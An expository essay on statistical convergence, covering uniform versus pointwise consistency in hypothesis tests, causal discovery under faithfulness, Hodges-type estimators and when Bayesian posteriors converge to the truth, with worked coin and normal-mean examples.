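An experiment can also separate the two worlds, because they share a distribution only when nobody intervenes. If we set the heating output at random, the indoor temperature will change with it in one world but not in the other. With enough trials, a test of whether Y and Z are correlated will distinguish the two worlds without assuming Faithfulness. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) pursues this approach. Researchers cannot use it where experiments would be unethical or too expensive, and those are the cases where they most need methods that learn causes from observation alone.

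## Can a convergent method say how much data is enough?

If a method has only a pointwise guarantee, the sample size needed can depend on which distribution is true. When we use the n^(−1/4) rule to test whether a coin is fair, the number of tosses needed depends on the coin's bias, which is what we are trying to learn.

Suppose someone applies the rule after a million tosses of a coin with bias 0.51. The cut-off is 0.0316, so the rule rejects fairness only if the frequency of heads is at least 0.5316 or at most 0.4684. The frequency has mean 0.51 and standard deviation 0.0005, so rejection would require a frequency at least 43 standard deviations from the mean. The rule will almost certainly return "fair", as it would for a fair coin, and the result doesn't indicate that the sample is too small.

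A more sensitive rule does better with this coin but fails in the same way for biases closer to one half, because every test's probability of rejection is continuous in the bias. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions can differ in the probability of any event by at most the square root of half their Kullback–Leibler divergence. For n tosses of a fair coin and a coin with bias 0.5 + d, the divergence is about 2n·d² when d is small, so the two rejection probabilities differ by at most about d√n. With a million tosses and a bias of 0.50001, the difference is at most about one percentage point, so any test that accepts a fair coin 95% of the time will accept this unfair one at least 94% of the time.

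### Leaving a gap

We can get a uniform guarantee by excluding the biases that cause the trouble. Suppose the background assumptions say that the bias is either exactly 0.5 or at least d away from it. Answer "fair" if the frequency f is within d/2 of one half, and "unfair" otherwise. Whichever kind of coin we have, a wrong answer requires f to miss the true bias by at least d/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that by

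2 × exp(−nd²/2).

The bias does not appear in this bound, so we can solve for n before the first toss. To keep the chance of error at or below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2 log(2/δ)/d².

For a margin of 0.05 and a 1% chance of error, this gives 4,239 tosses, though the bound is conservative and about 2,650 would be enough. The bound rises to about 106,000 tosses for a margin of 0.01 and 10.6 million for 0.001.

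The guarantee does not cover a coin inside the gap. With the margin at 0.05, a coin with bias 0.52 gets the answer "fair" about 74% of the time after 4,239 tosses, and this probability tends to 1 as the tosses continue. Someone who uses the rule must either believe there are no such coins or not mind missing them.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, build the second attitude into their definition. They call a test uniformly consistent if its largest type I error probability tends to 0 and, for every d > 0, so does its largest type II error probability over alternatives at least d away from the null. The n^(−1/4) rule meets this more lenient definition. It can take a very long time to detect a slightly unfair coin, but for any d we can say how many tosses it needs to detect, with high probability, any coin at least that unfair. For some other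 problems, no test is uniformly consistent even in this sense.

### The mean of an unrestricted distribution

One of them is testing whether a distribution has mean 0 when we know almost nothing else about it. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that any test that keeps its level here has no useful power against any alternative, however far its mean is from 0.

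The proof hides a large part of the mean in an event too rare to show up. Take any distribution P with mean 1 and a sample of 1,000. Let Q be the distribution that follows P with probability 0.99999 and otherwise gives the value −99,999. The mean of Q is

0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 99,999 = 0,

so Q belongs to the null. But a sample of 1,000 from Q contains no such outlier with probability 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%, and it is then simply a sample from P. A test that rejects Q at most 5% of the time can therefore reject P at most 5%/0.99, or 5.05%, of the time.

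In general, let P have mean μ and let the outlier have probability p. Placing it at −(1 − p)μ/p makes the mean of Q equal to 0. If the test has level α, its power against P is at most

α/(1 − p)^n.

This holds for every p > 0, and the bound tends to α as p tends to 0, so the power is at most α.

The argument needs a class of distributions that contains all these mixtures. The course notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* point out that the distributions with finite variance form such a class, and that also requiring all higher moments to be finite makes no difference. They also give an example in which the ordinary t-test fails badly. In one version of it, a bet wins $1 on every play except about one in 19,500, when it loses about $19,500. The mean payoff is 0, but there is a 95% chance that 1,000 plays will all be wins, in which case the one-sided t-test wrongly indicates that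 the bet is favourable. Recording more plays doesn't prevent this error in general, because for any number of plays there is a bet with a rarer and larger loss.

Yet if the variance is finite, a Chernoff-consistent test exists. One such test rejects "the mean is 0" when the sample mean is at least n^(−1/4) away from 0. The proof is the same as for the fair-coin rule, with the unknown variance σ² in place of 1/4, the largest possible variance of a toss. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a false rejection is at most σ²/√n. If the mean is some μ other than 0, the probability of a type II error has the same bound once n exceeds 16/μ⁴, so both probabilities tend to 0.

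This is consistent with Bahadur and Savage, because the bounds depend on σ². The distribution Q above has a variance of at least 99,999, so for Q the bound σ²/√n stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until there are about 10 billion observations. Someone who knows that σ² is at most 1 can instead use the cut-off √(1/(αn)), which by Chebyshev's inequality keeps level α at every sample size and still gives power tending to 1. The assumption works because it rules out the mixtures. Knowing the range of the data also rules them out.

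If measurements are normally distributed, we can use the data to decide when to stop. As Lin notes, no estimator of a normal mean is uniformly consistent if the variance is unknown, since for any fixed n the variance might be too large for n measurements to give an accurate estimate. But Charles Stein showed in 1945 that we can get around this by sampling in two stages. Suppose we want our estimate to be within 0.5 of the true mean with probability 95%, and 20 initial measurements have a standard deviation of 3. The cut-off of the t-distribution is 2.093, so the total sample should be (2.093 × 3/0.5)², or 158 measurements. The method has at least a 95% chance of success whatever the true mean and variance are.

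Without normality, this approach fails too. Bahadur and Savage's theorem covers any sampling plan that stops with probability 1, as Chen (2023) sets out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Under P, such a plan has a 99% chance of stopping within some number N of observations, and we can make the outlier rare enough to be unlikely in a sample of N. Chen also restates why confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage are useless here. If an interval contains the true mean with probability at least 95% under every distribution in the class, then under every distribution it also contains any other given number, such as a million, with probability at least 95%.

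### Large effects that leave no trace

Robins and colleagues found a similar gap in causal inference. They consider an exposure X, a later outcome Y and an unobserved variable Z that may affect both. In their linear example, all three have variance 1 and

X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The causal effect of X on Y is b, but the correlation between them is b + ac. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the two parts cancel and X and Y are uncorrelated. Faithfulness excludes such cases, so under that assumption, if X and Y are independent, X does not cause Y. One method is therefore to test for independence at a significance level that shrinks slowly as the sample grows, answer "no effect" if the test does not reject, and otherwise give no conclusion, because Z alone could explain a correlation. Given Faithfulness, this method is pointwise consistent, meaning that its probability of giving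 a wrong answer tends to 0 in every possible world.

But Faithfulness allows near-cancellation. If c is −0.79, the correlation is 0.009, and a 5% test needs about 130,000 observations to detect it with 90% power. If c is −0.799, it needs about 13 million. In both cases, raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by 0.72 standard deviations. So at a given sample size, the method can be wrong even when the effect is large, whereas the test in the coin problem overlooks only coins that are nearly fair.

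Robins and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this. Even by their lenient definition, no test of whether X affects Y is uniformly consistent when Z is unobserved, except for methods that never settle on an answer in any world. At every sample size, some faithful world with a large effect gives X and Y almost the same distribution as a world with no effect. A method that returns "no effect" in the world without an effect will therefore also return it in the world with a large one. The theorem covers all tests, including Bayesian ones, and for the same reason no valid confidence interval for the effect can shrink to the true value.

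Uniform consistency can fail even without hidden causes if the time order of the variables is unknown. In linear models with normal noise, it fails whenever hidden causes are possible, no matter which other variables researchers measure.

Randomising the exposure solves the problem because Z then has no influence on X, so a is 0 and the correlation reflects only the causal effect. Uniformly consistent tests exist for correlations and for differences between two probabilities, so an experimenter can choose a sample size in advance.

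For observational data, Robins and colleagues describe the options as controversial. One is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the conclusion would change with different amounts of hidden influence. In the linear example, if we assume that neither a nor c exceeds 0.3 in absolute value, then b lies within 0.09 of the correlation, which we can estimate as precisely as we like. This gives a range of effects instead of a single value, but with a uniform guarantee.

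### Adjusting for a variable with many values

If Z is observed and has a small, fixed number of values, a uniformly consistent test exists, because we can compare people with the same value of Z. Robins and colleagues add that this no longer holds when Z is continuous or has many values, unless we make assumptions about how smoothly the probabilities of X and Y vary with Z.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose Z has a million equally likely values and we have 100 observations, so the chance that some value occurs twice is below 0.5%. In a "fresh flip" world, a new coin flip decides both X and Y for each observation, whatever Z is. X and Y are then dependent given Z, since each determines the other. In a "lookup table" world, somebody flipped a coin once for each value of Z and recorded the results, and X and Y both equal the result recorded for Z. Z then fixes both X and Y, so they are independent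 given Z.

As long as no value of Z repeats, we can't tell the two worlds apart, because in both, X and Y always agree and their shared values look like coin flips. If a test rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time for every lookup table, its average rejection rate over all the tables is also at most 5%. It therefore rejects conditional independence at most 5.5% of the time in the fresh-flip world, although the dependence there is as strong as it can be.

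In 2020 Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that if a test of conditional independence for continuous variables keeps its level for every null distribution with a density, its power against any alternative is no greater than that level. This is the counterpart of Bahadur and Savage's theorem, and it holds even when the variables are measured exactly.

They also proposed a test with a uniform guarantee under extra assumptions. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and checks whether the products average to 0. In large samples, the level holds approximately for all the null distributions at once if the two regressions are accurate enough, which roughly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The researcher has to judge how well a regression method predicts, which is a more familiar question than whether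 some distribution has an unusual form. However, the test can miss a dependence that is positive for some values of Z and equally negative for others, because the products then average to 0.

Matey Neykov, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and Larry Wasserman showed in 2021 how a smoothness assumption helps in testing whether X and Y are independent given Z. Suppose X and Y have a few categories each, Z lies between 0 and 1, and the distribution of X and Y changes only gradually with Z. A test that sorts Z into bins can then control both errors uniformly, provided the alternative is at least a certain distance from conditional independence. The smallest distance that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the sample size. Halving that distance takes about 5.7 times as much data, while halving the smallest detectable bias of a coin takes four times as much.

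### Strong faithfulness

For causal graphs, the counterpart of leaving a gap around one half is to strengthen Faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed a version for normally distributed variables. It uses partial correlations, which measure how far two variables are correlated once we hold certain others fixed. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if:

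Every partial correlation that the graph does not require to be 0 exceeds λ in absolute value.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary Faithfulness. For any fixed λ above 0, they prove that there is a uniformly consistent test of whether the true graph belongs to a given equivalence class. The test combines separate tests of all the partial correlations. There are finitely many of these, and the assumption rules out nonzero values near 0, so all the error probabilities go to 0 uniformly. The proof also works with hidden common causes.

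They defend the assumption as a natural extension of Faithfulness. For a given graph and any smooth prior over the causal strengths, a small enough λ makes the probability of the excluded distributions as low as one likes. But a small λ requires a large sample, and Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, show that even a very small λ can exclude most distributions. They generated random graphs with ten variables, each connected to two others on average, and drew the causal strengths uniformly between −1 and 1. The last column below gives the share of cases that violated the assumption. The middle column gives the approximate sample size needed to distinguish a single correlation of 0 from one of λ with a 1% chance of error.

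| λ | Observations needed | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,700 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | 265,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 27 million | about 70% |

The exactly unfaithful distributions have measure zero because each way of cancelling defines a thin surface in the space of causal strengths. Strong faithfulness also removes everything close to a surface, and there can be many surfaces, with six for just three fully connected variables. The number of surfaces depends heavily on the shape of the graph. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, Uhler and colleagues prove that the excluded share is at least about 9% if the connections form a tree, at least about 37% if they form a single loop, and more than 99.9% if one variable affects another through eight separate intermediaries.

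Large effects don't necessarily help. When Uhler and colleagues kept all the causal strengths well away from 0, far fewer trees violated the assumption, but the graphs with many parallel paths hardly improved, because strong effects can cancel each other as easily as weak ones can.

These shares were calculated with causal strengths distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Nobody knows that real causal strengths follow that distribution, so the shares are not estimates of how often real systems violate strong faithfulness. They would be higher if more strengths were near 0 and lower if more were near −1 and 1. Uhler and colleagues obtain similar bounds for a weaker condition that is essentially necessary for the PC algorithm, a standard method that builds a graph from tests of partial correlations. We therefore can't dismiss the result on the grounds that strong faithfulness demands more than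 is necessary.

A less demanding remedy, which Spirtes and Zhang use in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects*, is to let weak connections go undetected. For groups of three variables that are all connected to one another, their condition requires certain partial correlations to be at least a fixed fraction k of the corresponding direct effect. Only a weak effect can then produce a weak correlation. The drawback is that the method must sometimes leave the question undecided.

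### Hodges' estimator

Non-uniform convergence also matters when we select a model and then use it to estimate something. Joseph Hodges devised the classic example in the early 1950s. Given n normal measurements with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean μ, his estimator is the sample mean if that is more than n^(−1/4) away from 0, and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to using the n^(−1/4) cut-off to select between the models "μ = 0" and "any μ", then estimating μ in the selected model.

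As in the comparison of AIC and BIC, let the score be n times the average squared error, which is 1 for the ordinary sample mean. As n grows, the score of Hodges' estimator tends to 0 if μ = 0 and to 1 for any other fixed μ. Judged by these limits, it is never worse than the sample mean and sometimes far better. The worst case at each sample size looks very different:

| n | Score at μ = 0 | Worst score over all μ |
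|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 858 |

With 10,000 measurements, the cut-off is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If μ is 0.08, the estimator returns exactly 0 about 98% of the time, although the sample mean is typically eight standard errors from 0. Suppose someone reports a 95% confidence interval around the sample mean when the sample mean passes the cut-off, and otherwise reports that μ is 0. For this μ, the report is never right, because even when the sample mean exceeds 0.1, it is more than 1.96 standard errors above μ and the interval excludes μ. Yet for each fixed μ, the probability that the report is right tends to at least 95% as the number of measurements grows.

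With more data, the worst score gets worse and occurs at a smaller μ. Yang's theorem implies that it grows without limit after any consistent selection between these two models. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, prove a broader result for regression. For every estimator that sets the truly irrelevant coefficients to 0 with probability tending to 1, and every way of penalizing errors measured on the scale of 1/√n, the worst-case average penalty tends to the largest possible penalty, or to infinity if the penalty is unbounded. For squared error, this happens close to any set of coefficients that includes a zero, where one would expect such an estimator to help most. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) proves related results for Hodges-type estimators under weaker conditions.

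Leeb and Pötscher criticized the use of the oracle property to promote newer regression methods. An estimator with this property does as well, in the limit, as if an oracle had revealed which coefficients are 0. One such method, SCAD, had done well in a published simulation with three large coefficients and five that were exactly 0. Leeb and Pötscher reran the simulation with small values in place of the five zeros. SCAD's mean squared error reached about twice that of ordinary least squares with 60 observations, and about three times with 960. They quote a 1971 warning from the statistician Jaroslav Hájek: "Especially misinformative can be those limit results that are not uniform."

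Dropping one variable can also distort the estimated effect of another that we always keep. Suppose an outcome depends on x and w, which have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7, and the noise also has variance 1. We want to estimate the effect of x, and we use BIC to decide whether to keep w. With 10,000 observations and a coefficient of 0.028 for w, BIC drops w about 85% of the time. The estimated coefficient of x then absorbs part of the effect of w. Overall, the usual 95% interval for the coefficient of x, calculated as if we had chosen the model in advance, contains the true value only about 56% of the time.

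Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that consistent selection has no effect on later inference in large samples. The myth comes from the pointwise limit. For any fixed coefficient of w, BIC eventually makes the right choice almost every time, and the interval's coverage tends to 95%. But at every sample size, some coefficients are too small for BIC to detect reliably and too large to ignore. In this example, the researcher can avoid the problem, if a wider interval is acceptable, by keeping w in the model whatever BIC selects. The interval for x is then about 40% wider than in the model without w, but it contains the true effect 95% of the time at every sample size and for every coefficient of w.

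## Does Bayesian updating converge to the truth?

A Bayesian answers a statistical question with a probability distribution over the possible answers. The prior is that distribution before the data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. To get the posterior by conditionalization, the Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the prior for a coin's bias θ is uniform between 0 and 1, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses the posterior density is proportional to θ^60 × (1 − θ)^40, with a mean of about 0.598 and a standard deviation of about 0.048. With 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation would be about 0.005. The posterior converges to the truth if it concentrates ever more tightly around the true bias as the tosses continue.

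### Certainty of convergence and convergence everywhere

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesian agents are certain, by the lights of their own priors, to converge:

Every prior assigns probability 1 to some set of parameter values at which Bayesian updating converges to the truth. If the true value θ is in this set, then for every neighbourhood U of θ, the posterior probability of U converges to 1 with probability 1 under P_θ as the sample grows.

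The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, that different parameter values give different distributions, and some mild technical conditions. Bayesian consistency, which David Freedman studied in the 1960s, allows no exceptional set:

For every θ in the parameter space, if θ is the true value, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ converges in probability to 1 as the sample size grows.

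The proof of Doob's theorem shows why it needs so few assumptions. An agent's probability for a hypothesis today equals the average of its possible values tomorrow, weighted by the agent's own probabilities for tomorrow's data. This makes it a martingale, and since it stays between 0 and 1, it converges with probability 1. Its limit is the probability of the hypothesis given the entire infinite sequence of data. By the law of large numbers, that sequence determines the true distribution and hence θ, so the limit is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lévy's 0-1 law gives the same convergence for any event that the entire sequence determines, and *Learning Probabilities* (2019) lists it among the standard results of this kind. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof, most of which is needed to show that a measurable function can recover θ from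 the data.

The probability in Doob's theorem is the agent's own prior probability, so the guarantee can be empty. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a prior with all its mass on the value 0. The posterior also stays at 0, so the agent never learns the true value if it isn't 0. The theorem still holds because the agent gives all other values probability 0.

Miller replies that this is a bad prior and that a theorem gives a strong guarantee for well-chosen ones. If the parameter is a finite list of numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere, consistency can fail only on a set of parameter values with volume zero. But he concedes that the theorem does not identify this set, a limitation that *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also stresses. The theorem therefore cannot show that the posterior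 is consistent at a particular value.

If there are countably many hypotheses and each has a positive prior probability, a set with prior probability 1 must include them all, so the posterior converges under every one of them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows this for independent and identically distributed data. With more than countably many hypotheses, most must have probability 0, and the true one may belong to a set of probability 0 on which Doob's theorem does not guarantee convergence.

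### Schwartz's conditions

Lorraine Schwartz gave conditions in 1965 that guarantee convergence under a particular true distribution P₀. Let U be a neighbourhood of P₀. Her theorem, which Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, takes as his starting point, requires that:

1. Some test of P₀ against everything outside U has a type I error probability that tends to 0 and a largest type II error probability that also tends to 0.
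2. For every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions P with K(P₀, P) < δ.

Here K(P₀, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p₀/p) over observations from P₀. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of U tends to 1 almost surely.

The likelihood ratio of a distribution is the probability it gives the data divided by the probability P₀ gives them. The posterior probability of everything outside U is the integral of this ratio over the distributions outside U, weighted by the prior, divided by the same integral over all distributions. For a distribution within δ of P₀, the law of large numbers keeps the ratio above e^(−δn) from some point on. The prior gives such distributions positive probability, so the denominator also stays above e^(−δn) from some point on. Applying a uniform test to separate blocks of data and taking a vote gives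 a test whose error probabilities fall exponentially. Because such a test exists, the numerator falls below about e^(−cn) for some c > 0. We can choose δ smaller than c, so the quotient tends to 0.

For the coin, any prior with a positive density meets both conditions at every bias. So Doob's exceptional set is empty, and the posterior converges to the true bias, whatever it is.

Schwartz's second condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives the example of observations from an interval of length 1 whose location is unknown. The divergence between any two locations is infinite, because each allows observations that the other rules out, so no continuous prior can meet the condition. But if the observations are uniform on the interval, the data quickly exclude all but a narrow range of locations, about 0.02 wide on average after 100 observations.

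### Posteriors that converge to something false

Freedman showed in 1963 that a posterior can settle on a false distribution even though the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one. In a small version of his construction, we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, record the number of tosses, and start again, so a run takes i tosses with probability 1/2^i.

Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent gives probability one half to the hypothesis that it has bias 0.25. The agent divides the other half among hypotheses B₁, B₂, B₃, …, where Bₖ says that the coin is fair but somebody discards every run of exactly k tosses. Nobody discards any tosses, so all the hypotheses are false. But Bₖ differs from the truth only in an event of probability 1/2^k for large k, so some of the hypotheses are as close to the truth as one likes.

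Suppose the prior probability of Bₖ is proportional to exp(−4^k). After 1,000 runs, the lengths from 1 to 7 have almost certainly all occurred, which refutes B₁ to B₇. The data are about e^288 times more likely under the surviving hypotheses than under a bias of 0.25. However, the survivors' total prior probability was below e^(−65,000), so the agent is practically certain that the bias is 0.25.

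More data do not help, because the prior probability of the Bₖ not yet ruled out shrinks faster than the evidence against a bias of 0.25 grows. After n runs, that evidence is about e^(0.288n), but the shortest run length not yet observed is near log₂ n, so the remaining Bₖ have a prior probability of roughly e^(−n²). If the prior probabilities were proportional to 1/2^k instead, the remaining Bₖ would easily outweigh the bias of 0.25, and the posterior would converge to the truth. Schwartz's second condition fails here because every Bₖ gives probability 0 to a possible outcome, which makes its divergence from the truth infinite.

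Freedman proved in 1965 that inconsistency is typical in a topological sense, so it does not require a prior designed by somebody who knew the truth. Among all pairs of a true distribution on the positive integers and a prior, those for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set. For a typical pair, the average posterior probability of any nonempty open set of distributions comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, so the posterior never settles on one distribution.

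Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unreliable when the parameter space is very large. Kleijn thinks the theorem shows only that a condition on the prior is missing, and Schwartz had already supplied one. I find his reading more plausible, since nobody picks a prior at random from a topological space. But Persi Diaconis and Freedman found that even very natural priors can lead to inconsistency, as Shalizi (2009) notes in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. In an example they gave in 1986, each measurement is an unknown quantity plus an error from an unknown symmetric distribution. With a standard type of prior for the error distribution, the estimate of the quantity can swing between two wrong values forever.

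These failures can occur only when each observation has infinitely many possible values. Kleijn shows that if the number of possible values is finite, the posterior is consistent whenever the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every distribution.

### From Bayes factors to tests

Let F be the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis against the alternative. Kleijn calls F consistent if F → 0 in probability under every distribution in the alternative and 1/F → 0 in probability under every distribution in the null. If F is consistent, the test that rejects the null when F < 1 is Chernoff-consistent, because the probability of rejection tends to 0 under every distribution in the null and to 1 under every distribution in the alternative. The same is true for any other fixed positive threshold.

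For a fair coin against a uniform prior on the bias, the Bayes factor after h heads in n tosses is

F = (n + 1) × (number of ways to choose h from n)/2ⁿ.

This test wrongly rejects a fair coin about 3.5% of the time with 100 tosses, about 0.3% with 10,000 and about 0.03% with a million. The error rate falls in much the same way for the normal mean in the Jeffreys–Lindley conflict.

Bayes factors can consistently test almost any hypothesis if convergence is required only with prior probability 1. Kleijn proves that, for independent and identically distributed data and under mild conditions, the posterior distinguishes any measurable hypothesis from its negation in this sense, including the hypothesis that a coin's bias is rational, for which no Chernoff-consistent test exists. Suppose an agent gives half the prior to the rational biases, with a positive probability for each, and spreads the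 other half uniformly over all biases between 0 and 1. The posterior probability that the bias is rational then tends to 1 at every rational bias and to 0 at almost every irrational one. Like Cover's test, the agent must fail at some irrational biases. Doob's theorem allows this because the set of those biases has prior probability 0.

### When the prior excludes the truth

Suppose an agent is sure that a coin has bias 0.6 or 0.4 and gives each probability one half, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After h heads in n tosses, the logarithm of the odds is

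(2h − n) × log 1.5.

For a fair coin this is an unbiased random walk, which moves up or down by about 0.405 with equal probability. Such a walk almost surely rises above every positive value and falls below every negative value infinitely often. The posterior probability that the bias is 0.6 therefore rises above 99.9% and falls below 0.1% infinitely often, so it never converges. The same happens for any two biases p and 1 − p, with step size log(p/(1 − p)).

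The agent does not stay undecided between the two hypotheses. The typical distance of the walk from 0 grows like √n, so the agent is usually very confident of one of them:

| Tosses of a fair coin | Chance that one false hypothesis has over 99% posterior probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The agent did not expect this, because the posterior converges to the truth under either of the two hypotheses and the prior therefore gives convergence probability 1. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, make the general point that an agent whose prior excludes the truth still believes that Doob's theorem applies, and gives probability 0 to the data on which convergence fails.

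If the true bias is 0.51, the tie is broken. The log odds now drift upwards by about 0.008 per toss, and the posterior converges to 0.6. This hypothesis is false, but it is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under some restrictions, the posterior concentrates on the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Gelman and Shalizi give the rate. If h(θ) is the divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth per observation, and h* is the lowest value that the prior allows, the posterior density at θ is roughly

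(prior density at θ) × exp(−n(h(θ) − h*)).

Shalizi extends this to data with complicated dependence. In his main example, a process produces 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite order k, where the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. None is true, because there is no limit to how far back one may have to look to tell whether the current block of 1s has even length so far. But higher orders come closer to the truth, so with a suitable prior the posterior probability of each fixed order tends to 0. His theorems need conditions that involve both the prior and the true process. When every hypothesis is false, he sees no way, at least with his methods, to guarantee convergence by conditions on the prior alone.

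Gelman and Shalizi point out that the hypothesis nearest the truth may give wrong values for the quantities scientists care about, and may not even predict best. They say they have never seen a social science model that came close to containing the truth. They also doubt that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis would help, since someone would have to specify how probable the data are under it.

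Their remedy is to check the model against the data without first specifying a rival. This works very well in the coin example. If the bias is 0.6 or 0.4, the frequency of heads in 10,000 tosses falls between 0.45 and 0.55 with probability below one in 10^20. If the coin is fair, the frequency almost always falls in that range, so it shows that something is wrong even while the posterior probability of one of the two biases is near 1. But the check is not part of conditionalization, and the agent needs some other reason to change the prior.

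### Adding hypotheses along the way

Scientists often think of the right hypothesis only after seeing some data. A standard Bayesian cannot add it then, because a hypothesis outside the prior keeps probability 0 forever. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism, which reserves some prior probability for hypotheses nobody has formulated yet. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask whether such an agent converges to the truth once it has added the true hypothesis.

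Bayesian updating converges to the truth if there is a limit on how many more hypotheses will arrive. After the last one arrives, the agent is a standard Bayesian who gives the truth a positive probability. If new hypotheses never stop arriving, this can prevent convergence, because people may tailor them to past data.

Suppose the coin is fair and the agent already has that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis that makes the exact sequence so far certain, gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads, and treats all later tosses as fair. Under the true hypothesis, the sequence had a probability of about one in a million. Even if the new hypothesis gets only a thousandth of the true hypothesis's prior probability, it is now about 1,000 times as probable, and the agent expects heads with probability close to 90%. The next toss does little to refute it. Later somebody proposes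 another hypothesis of this kind, fitted to the longer record, and so on. Because the reserve of prior probability is limited, each new hypothesis may have to start with half as much as the one before, but slightly longer waits between proposals offset this. The agent's prediction for the next toss therefore returns to about 90% infinitely often.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by giving new hypotheses no credit for old data. When a hypothesis arrives, the agent acts as if the hypothesis had assigned the past data the same probability that the agent did, so the hypothesis can gain only by predicting later data well. Once someone formulates the true hypothesis, the agent's probabilities for the next observation almost surely converge to the true ones, whatever other hypotheses arrive and whatever prior probabilities they receive within the limit.

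In some cases, the repaired rule excludes important evidence. Many physicists took general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for the theory, though astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. An agent who follows the rule could not count that success as evidence. The rule protects against hypotheses fitted to the data, but it also denies support to a theory that explains old data without having been adjusted to fit them.

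### Do convergence theorems answer the charge that priors are arbitrary?

Critics of Bayesianism object that two scientists with the same data can reach different conclusions because they started from different priors. The usual reply is that enough data will bring their conclusions together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose every event that has positive probability for agent Q also has positive probability for agent P. Then, with Q-probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events tends to 0 as they update on more shared data.

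Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, defend this reply but make explicit that agreement is guaranteed only if the priors are close enough. For example, suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another has a uniform prior for its bias. If the coin is fair, the second agent's probability of heads on the next toss converges to one half, so they come to agree about the next toss. But whatever the data, the first agent gives probability 1 to the frequency of heads tending to exactly one half, while the second gives it probability 0.

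Their own theorem identifies the data on which agreement about the next observation occurs. It concerns computable priors, whose probabilities a program can calculate to any precision, and which give every finite record a positive probability. Let ν and μ be two such priors, and count μ as close to ν if the average under ν of

log(ν(first n observations)/μ(first n observations))

stays bounded as n grows. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for ν if it passes every test of a certain computable kind for patterns that have probability 0 under ν. The theorem says that these are exactly the sequences on which, for every μ close to ν, the divergences between the two priors' successive predictions have a finite sum. "With probability 1" thus gives way to a definite set of sequences. The uniform prior is not close to the fair coin in this sense, because the average grows like ½ log n.

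Merging is a good answer to worries about the exact numbers in a prior, but not to worries about what the prior leaves out, because agents can also agree on something false. For example, if a coin has bias 0.51, agents who allow only 0.6 and 0.4 will all become certain of 0.6, whatever positive probabilities they gave the two values at the start.

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot used the convergence theorems to argue against Bayesianism. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s forever, and the question is whether it will eventually print only 0s. An agent gives "yes" a prior probability of one half, with a positive probability for each sequence that ends in unbroken 0s, and otherwise treats the digits as fair coin tosses. After any finite record, a long enough run of 0s would push the posterior probability of "yes" above one half. On a typical sequence, in the topological sense, the posterior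 therefore rises above one half infinitely often. A typical sequence also contains infinitely many 1s, so the true answer is "no" and the agent fails to converge to it. The agent nevertheless gives this failure probability 0. Belot argued that a rational agent should be allowed some doubt about whether it will converge, and that Bayesianism forbids this doubt.

One reply is that topological size is no guide to probability. Somebody who thinks the digits are fair coin tosses has good reason to ignore sequences with such extraordinary runs of 0s. Another reply is that no method gets this question right on every sequence, so Bayesians are not the only ones who fail. But neither reply fully meets the objection, which is about the agent's certainty of success. An agent who knows that every method fails on some sequence might reasonably give some probability to its own method failing on the actual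 one.

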